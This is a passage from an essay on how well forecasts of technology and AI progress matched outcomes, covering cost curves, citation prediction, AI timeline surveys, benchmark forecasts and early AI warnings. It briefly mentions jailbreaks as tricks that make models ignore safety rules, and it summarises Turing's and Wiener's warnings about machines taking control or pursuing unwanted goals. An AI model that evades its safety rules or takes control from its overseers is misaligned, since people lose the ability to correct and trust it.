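The constant μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, so it is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

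If Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, whereas if Moore's law does, it can only wait. But the laws are hard to tell apart, because production of a successful technology usually grows at a steady rate too. Suppose the natural log of total production rises by 0.25 a year while the natural log of cost falls by 0.10. Production then doubles about every 2.8 years, and the cost falls by 24% in that time, so Wright's law with w = 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 fits exactly as well as Moore's.

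Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested how well these two laws and four others would have forecast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better than Moore's. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

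### How far a trend can miss

A cost forecast is of little use to a planner who doesn't know how wrong it might be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) therefore treats Moore's law as a random walk, in which the log of the cost changes each year by a constant μ plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so the forecast becomes less certain the further ahead it extends.

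For solar panels they estimated that the log of the cost fell by 0.10 a year, with yearly noise of 0.15. A forecast for ten years ahead then works like this:

- Central estimate: e^(−0.10 × 10) = e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost
- Standard deviation of the log cost: 0.15 × √10 = 0.47
- Range of one standard deviation either way: e^(−1.47) to e^(−0.53), or 23% to 59% of today's cost

That range assumes the true trend is known, but the trend is an estimate from 33 yearly changes. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate widens the range to about 21% to 63%. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and allowing for that as well widens it to about 18% to 76%. Under the model, the real cost would still fall outside this wider range about a third of the time.

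Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and from that price the model's central forecast for 2023 was about $0.30 in 2013 money. By the end of 2023, panels sold for less than $0.20 on the world market, well below the central forecast but inside the model's 95% range of about $0.07 to $1.25. This is only weak evidence for the model, because the range was so wide and solar panels are a single technology.

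The hindcasts are a better test. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the preceding six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the model predicted, though progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons. The agreement is partly built in, because they set how strongly good and bad years persist in the model to match the size of the errors. But they had to fit all 20 horizons with that one number.

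Selection bias is a more serious problem. The researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. The tests therefore show how well a trend predicts the cost of a technology that keeps improving, but are less useful for recognising such a technology.

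### Formulas compared with experts

Trend forecasts also did relatively well in the audits of old predictions, but those audits took the trends and the expert judgements from different documents about different subjects. Jing Meng and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2021. They took experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies, made their own forecasts using Wright's and Moore's laws, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* reports that the ranges based on the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

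According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a climate research centre's summary of the study, the formulas' central estimates were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the six technologies all benefited from the same climate policies, so the results are closer to one test than to six. The researchers warned against concluding that formulas generally beat experts.

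Experts on wind power made the same kind of error. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares a survey from 2015 with one from 2020. Costs had fallen so much faster than expected that the experts' new cost forecasts for 2050 were half the old ones.

A formula needs years of data, which a new technology doesn't have. One solution is to ask experts about the technology itself, which they can plausibly judge better than its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex each component was and how much of it builders had to customise for each site. They then based their projections on the rates at which similar technologies had become cheaper. When they tried this on solar and wind power, the projected ranges mostly overlapped with real costs.

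A forecast can be wrong even if its learning rate is correct. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable models with the same learning rate can give very different forecasts. One model may assume that experience with one design, or in one country, lowers costs for all the others, while another may not.

### Why a trend gives no warning of a new use

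A cost trend can only begin once someone is making the product and recording its cost. By then people know at least one use for it, and the cost data don't show what the next use will be.

The cost of reading DNA, for example, fell by more than half in an average year in Farmer and Lafond's data, faster than the cost of transistors. Someone who extended the trend in 2003 could have predicted that reading a great deal of DNA from one patient would soon be affordable. One of the first large medical uses was testing a pregnant woman's blood for chromosome disorders in the fetus, which companies began selling in 2011. The test depended on the 1997 discovery that fragments of fetal DNA circulate in the mother's blood. From the trend alone, a doctor could have predicted only the price, but one who also knew about the discovery could have made a good forecast of the test and its date.

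Forecasts from Wright's law also depend on future uses that the law can't predict. *From Sputnik to Starship* predicts that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the weight launched each year keeps growing by 13.3% annually. If people don't find enough worthwhile things to put in orbit, the cost will fall more slowly.

### Predicting which papers will matter

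The tracing studies followed citations back from patents and treatments to the research behind them. Several groups have since tried to predict these links.

*Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (2019), by B. Ian Hutchins and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, describes a system that predicts whether a clinical trial or medical guideline will eventually cite a paper. Its inputs include whether the paper is about people, animals or molecules, and what kinds of research cite it in its first two years. Papers cited early by researchers who study patients are more likely to be cited later in a trial or guideline.

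The system was right 84% of the time, but that is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers never get a clinical citation. The team also reported a score of 0.56 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that get cited with the share of cited papers that the system flags. In a hypothetical example consistent with both results, 180 of 1,000 papers eventually get a clinical citation, and the system flags 180 papers, 101 of them correctly. It wrongly flags 79 papers and misses 79 others, so it is right 84% of the time. Predicting "no" for every paper would be right 82% of the time. But 56% of the flagged papers get cited, against about 10% of the rest, which would be valuable information for a funder.

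James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT introduced a system called DELPHI in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021). It tracks how papers, authors and journals in biotechnology connect over time, and predicts which papers will be among the 5% most central in the network of citations. In a test on past data, it picked out 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014.

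A random 5% of papers would include about one of the 20 landmarks, so DELPHI clearly does better than chance. However, the test started from known successes, so it does not show how many flagged papers came to nothing. Flagging 5% of a million papers would produce a list of 50,000, and a funder would still have to find the 20 landmarks among them.

If funders relied on such a system, its predictions could also become self-fulfilling. The papers it ranked highly would attract money and attention, and then citations, so DELPHI would look more accurate without getting any better at identifying good research.

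### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

Systems that learn from a paper's early reception will miss work that has none. Qing Ke and colleagues measured how common such work is in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), using 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year it was published to its citations in the year it was cited most. For each year in between, they subtracted the paper's actual citations from the line's value and divided the result by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none). They then added up the results.

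A paper whose citations climb steadily scores zero. If a paper has no citations in its first five years and ten in its sixth, the straight line from its first year to its peak runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The gaps between that line and the actual yearly counts are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0, which add up to a score of 20. Papers that are rarely cited for decades and then become famous score in the thousands.

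The scores formed a continuous range, with no natural boundary between neglected papers and ordinary ones, so delayed recognition is not limited to a few famous cases. Many of the highest-scoring papers became important when researchers in a different field began using them.

In 1958, William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a quick way to make graphite oxide. The paper attracted little attention for almost half a century. In 2004 physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists soon found that the 1958 recipe was a convenient first step towards making it in bulk. A system that rated the paper by its citations in 1963 would have given it a low rating. That would have been reasonable, because the paper's main use depended on a discovery still 41 years away.

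### Predicting which ideas will meet

Another approach is to predict which ideas will be combined, instead of the fate of single papers. *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction in an exponentially growing knowledge network* (Mario Krenn and colleagues, 2023) compares ten methods for doing this in AI research. The methods use a network of about 64,000 concepts, built from 143,000 AI papers, in which two concepts are linked if a paper's title or abstract mentions both. They predict which unlinked pairs will become linked within a few years.

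The best methods used hand-chosen features, such as how many neighbours two concepts share. Given one pair that became linked and one that didn't, they ranked the linked pair higher more than 90% of the time. But 64,000 concepts make about two billion pairs, and few of them ever become linked. Suppose one in 1,000 unlinked pairs becomes linked within three years, and a method flags 90% of those pairs but also 10% of the others. In a million pairs, it flags 900 correctly and 99,900 wrongly. Fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs become linked, which is about nine times better than picking pairs at random.

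The network also contains only concepts that already have names. In 2016 it would have had no entry for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because researchers introduced it in 2017. A link shows only that somebody wrote about two concepts together, perhaps to report that combining them failed.

### Language models that predict results

Language models are trained on far more research than any person could read, so they may be able to predict how an experiment will turn out. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They wrote a second version of abstracts from recent neuroscience papers with the result changed, for example from a decrease in brain activity to an increase. Each model's choice was the version whose wording it assigned a higher probability. The models were right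 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the papers and found none. The test is still easier than real forecasting, because someone had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and narrowed the possible results to two.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a harder task, predicting which of two ideas for solving the same AI problem will score better on benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On a set of pairs about language processing, it scored 64%, while 25 human experts scored 49%, no better than guessing. It also scored 64% on unpublished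 ideas, whose results it could not have seen.

Models without the special training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. This suggests the skill came from practice on thousands of examples with known results. Few human researchers get such practice, because they see the outcomes of their own projects and seldom write down predictions about other people's.

Many research decisions have no benchmark to settle them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5,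 agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

With only 92 pairs, luck matters a great deal. If all 19 models shown in the paper had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% would have been between one in three and one in two. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of real skill. But Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI has evidently not improved performance on this task much.

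The researchers' own judgements were not much more consistent before the discussions, when they agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues raised the figure to 77% by adding the discussions and keeping only confident, clear-cut preferences. Project Hindsight had found similar disagreement among specialists in the 1960s. Since nobody carried out the proposals, the test can't show whether the researchers preferred the ones that would have worked.

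Two other tests used different standards and also found the models weak. *TastyBench* asked them which papers would gain citations fastest, and they did badly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with the research that scientists in four areas of computing later did. The models were fairly good at identifying the topics scientists worked on, but much worse at proposing the specific approaches they took. Expert reviewers gave the lowest marks to proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly bad ideas rather than missed opportunities. But low marks may not be reliable evidence of this, since reviewers in the 1960s might have rated a proposal to build on Hummers and Offeman's recipe just as poorly.

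### Why results are easier to predict than consequences

All these systems predict events within research. Hutchins's system, which predicts citations in clinical trials, comes closest to predicting an effect on people's lives, but research cited in a trial is still far from becoming a treatment. In the study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, most of the promising findings that reached a randomised trial had not led to a licensed treatment about 20 years later.

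Wen's test shows the difference because some of its pairs were jailbreaks, tricks that make a language model ignore its safety rules. A system may correctly predict which of two jailbreaks will work more often. But the harm the better one does depends on who hears about it, what they want to do, and how quickly companies fix the weakness, and the description of the idea doesn't include any of this.

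Researchers could try to train a system on social consequences directly, but they would need thousands of past examples with agreed outcomes, and historians still disagree about what the telephone did to society. The training data would also be old. A system that predicts citations after five years can learn from papers published as recently as 2021, but one that predicts effects after 25 years has to learn from papers published by 2001, when scientific publishing, industry and the law were different.

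Language models are especially hard to test on old research because their training data includes what happened next. A model that is given the 1977 work on RSA encryption and predicts secure online shopping may only be repeating that data. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1977. Luo and Wen largely avoided the problem by using papers that appeared after the models' training, but this works only when the outcome is known soon. If a model predicts the social effects that a 2026 paper will have in 2050, nobody can check the prediction until 2050.

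## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

Forecasts of when machines will match people, the oldest kind of AI forecast, are much harder to check than forecasts of a benchmark score or a company's revenue.

### When researchers expect machines to match people

In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, but anyone who always answered "not soon" would have been right too.

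Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's record, and her colleagues have run several much larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the two latest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a different team, describes a survey done in between.

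| Year of survey | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in the single year between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. This revision shows that the researchers had not expected systems this good so soon. It does not prove that their earlier forecasts were careless, because forecasters should change their dates when they learn something surprising. The 2019 team also asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

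The dates also depend heavily on the question. Other respondents in the 2023 survey estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should happen no later than when they can do every task. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for tasks. These researchers evidently did not have one consistent timetable in mind, so a planner should not rely heavily on the exact year.

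The surveys' narrower questions are easier to check. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

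### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the following four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For June 2022 the forecasters expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%, both at the very top of the range the forecasters had thought possible.

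The best system at the time solved 7% of the MATH problems, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt thought this forecast was bold, but Google's Minerva model came within two points of it in 2022.

A comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) helps explain the miss. In 2021 the only published results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without two techniques that Minerva used. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, and it generated many solutions and chose the most common answer. Influential papers on both techniques appeared in early 2022, after the forecasts. This is Popper's problem on a small scale, since the forecasters could extend the trend but not include the effect of methods that nobody had yet shown to work.

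The results on the other two benchmarks were less surprising. One tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and the other whether they could classify images altered to fool them. Progress on the altered images was slower than forecast. Part of the apparent overconfidence may also have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how much uncertainty people could express. One forecaster thought this might explain the miss on MMLU but almost certainly not the one on MATH.

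Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. The MATH score was slightly below his central estimate and the MMLU score was somewhat above his estimate for that test, but both were well within the ranges he gave. Seeing the first year's errors probably helped him, but two forecasts by one person are little evidence.

### The 2022 tournament

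The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test between June and October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

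By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. This table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
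| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had expected this around 2035 and the experts around 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) called it even more surprising than the benchmark results.

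The same improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so the results are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) also covers climate technology, where the forecasters were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

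Superforecasters are good at noticing that most things change slowly, and Tetlock's study of borders shows why that habit usually helps, but it seems to have hurt them on AI. The groups' main disagreement was over whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The results don't settle this disagreement, because someone can forecast 2025 test scores correctly and still be wrong about the risk of extinction.

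### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the same institute has surveyed a standing panel about once a month. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

One of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with early results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. When the survey's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports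 that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the long-run rate METR had published in 2025. The experts' forecast was therefore close to an extrapolation of the old trend, but progress had already sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own index of capabilities to April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

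The experts are still cautious over longer horizons. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning a commercial system that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 moves the median to around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8).

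Answers to these questions are easy to misread because they are predictions of what other panellists will say. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, originally presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched events. If everyone expected exactly 23% of the panel to say this, the chance of a majority saying it could be close to zero. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

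### Graded scenarios

A scenario describes a sequence of events, so it can be right about how those events relate even when its dates are wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a little-known AI researcher, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to become popular, models to improve by writing out their reasoning, and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who didn't notice the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander was by then working with Kokotajlo on a sequel, and he gave a general impression rather than scoring the predictions.

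The 2021 scenario was less accurate about society. In it, AI censorship and persuasion play a large role and help split the internet into ideological camps. By May 2026, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts, a co-author of the sequel had acknowledged that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared".

Kokotajlo and four others published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the programming of AI during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In early 2026, two of the five graded its predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast actual progress had been compared with the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

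If the rest of the scenario slips at the same rate, the dates move like this:

- January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027.
- The end of 2027 is about 33 months after publication, and 33/0.65 is about 51 months, which gives the middle of 2029.

The 65% figure depends on choices the graders made. They averaged across categories because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. On METR's measure of task length, progress was at 66% of the pace in the published graph. But that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace the forecasting model should have shown.

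Outsiders also graded the scenario, which predicted that agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The AI Futures Project used a best score of 74.5%, from an Anthropic model, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* credited the same model with 80% in August and a newer one with 82% in September, and called the forecast remarkably close. Anthropic had published two sets of scores, and the higher ones came from letting a model make several attempts and choosing the best. The scenario did not specify which kind of score the prediction referred to.

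*AI 2027 tracker* (2026), another independent effort, gives each prediction one of six labels, from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable", and lists the evidence on both sides. Using labels avoids a misleading average, but a label such as "On Track" depends more on the grader's judgement than a number does.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) slightly shortened its forecasters' timelines, after they had become less convinced of a fast timetable during 2025 and moved their dates later. Forecasters who respond properly to evidence should make revisions in both directions, whereas a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they were updating too slowly.

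### FrontierMath and the shape of benchmark scores

In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of problems meant to be difficult even for professional mathematicians. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. A few months later GPT-5 Pro solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved about 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

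In May 2026, users of the prediction market Manifold thought the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 80%. They gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?*).

Errors in the benchmark explain some of the late jump. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 48 problems and removed 7 after a review in June 2026. If correct solutions to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect set of solutions would have scored only 29 out of 48, or 60%. The actual maximum was probably higher, because some of the errors may not have affected the answers.

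OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, solving 55% of them against 25% of those it had. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the remaining 41 problems, which means it missed only one, so it must also have solved nearly all the problems OpenAI had not seen.

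Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which makes them easy to misjudge. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale, and a model's score depends on the gap between the two. Suppose a model starts at 5% and its odds of solving a typical problem triple every three months:

| Months | Score | Straight line through the first two scores |
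| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | 32% | 23% |
| 9 | 59% | 32% |
| 12 | 81% | 41% |
| 15 | 93% | 50% |

Even if a model improves at a steady rate, a forecaster who extends its early benchmark scores in a straight line will predict scores that are far too low. Near the top of the scale, the same method predicts scores that are too high, because a score can't pass 100% and the last unsolved problems are often the hardest or faulty. This may be why forecasters were too low on MATH, where scores started at 7%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already 72% when *AI 2027* came out. Respondents to a separate survey expected the SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%.

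Most benchmark errors have still been underestimates. One reason is that researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, and replace a benchmark once models saturate it, so scores have more room to exceed a forecast than to fall short of it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. Given what happened with MATH and Tier 4, forecasters should be reluctant to predict that this score will stay low for long.

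Forecasts about whole activities have also been too low. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, published ten qualitative predictions for the year. By early March, its numerical forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low. That summer, its author reconsidered a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal.

### Revenue, productivity and influence

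Two forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by late 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) analyses the 2025 survey, whose respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. One respondent expected it to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but the survey's organisers recorded $30.5 billion. The survey's respondents were, however, too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

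Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite mistake in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He expected one company's AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) calls this his clearest miss, because the best figure that spring was $60 billion. A second review, *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), says he was also wrong to predict that freely available models would fall far behind, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders.

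AI's effects on people's work have mostly been smaller than forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project judged that progress towards this was at 17% of the predicted pace. Most of the shortfall came from the forecasters later lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff typically thought AI doubled their coding speed, but people's impressions are weaker evidence than a trial, and coding is only part of research.

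The scenario was more accurate about adoption. It correctly predicted that in 2025 personal AI agents would struggle to gain widespread use while specialised coding agents spread quickly.

Expectations of AI's overall effect on society have risen, though nobody can check them for many years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. In a later wave of the survey, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), forecasters thought rapid progress might add ten years to life expectancy.

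Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, erred in both directions on revenue, and overestimated AI's early effects on productivity and persuasion. Only a few forecasts covered productivity or persuasion, and they were mostly by people who expect AI to transform society very soon, so their errors may not be typical.

### An input that outsiders got wrong

Many forecasters extrapolate from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies rarely publish this number, so outsiders estimate it from prices, chip purchases and other clues. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable models in the world, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote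 that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had produced most of the recent gains.

Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, had guessed that some of these models started with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he worked out how his assumptions would have to change if the real figure was a quarter of that. He also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. An earlier warning came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) recorded a correction from Anthropic that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

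If the overestimates grew over time, outsiders also misjudged how quickly algorithms were improving. Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, or 36 times in two years. Suppose outsiders were right about the compute behind 2024's models but four times too high for 2026's. The models' performance is known, so better algorithms must account for the difference:

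- Efficiency gain over two years: 36 × 4 = 144
- Efficiency gain per year: √144 = 12

If outsiders had overestimated every year's models by the same factor, the error would cancel out and the sixfold rate would still be right.

The difference matters most for predicting what happens if companies can no longer increase their compute. In this example, a forecaster using the public estimates would expect a 36-fold gain over two years from algorithms alone, when the true rate would give 144-fold. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that slower growth in compute will delay superintelligence. Slower growth may still cause a delay, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

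The compute used before the final stages of training is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

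## What the authors of foundational AI work expected, and what followed

Unlike people who answer surveys about AI, researchers who invent an AI method are usually trying to explain it rather than predict the future, and any predictions about its uses take up only a sentence or two of their paper. Those sentences are still good evidence of what they expected, because they wrote them before anyone knew what the method would lead to.

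### Turing, Wiener and Good

The earliest warnings concerned thinking machines in general. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, who should then expect them "to take control". He gave no date for this, but in 1950 he had predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner into thinking it was human at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. Language models did this in experiments by 2024, roughly 25 years later than he predicted.

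Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), wrote in *Science* in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He argued that people should make sure such a machine's goal is the one they really want, because it may achieve the goal in a way they would hate. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author.

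The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. He thought someone would probably build one before 2000, which was wrong. But he also expected it to use a very large artificial neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI. (He guessed that tiny radio transmitters might connect the network's parts, and they don't.)

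All three men identified a problem that researchers now work on, and nobody yet knows whether its worst consequences will happen. A government that believed their warnings would not have known which research to watch, as was also true of Soddy's warnings about atomic energy.

### Generative adversarial networks and deepfakes

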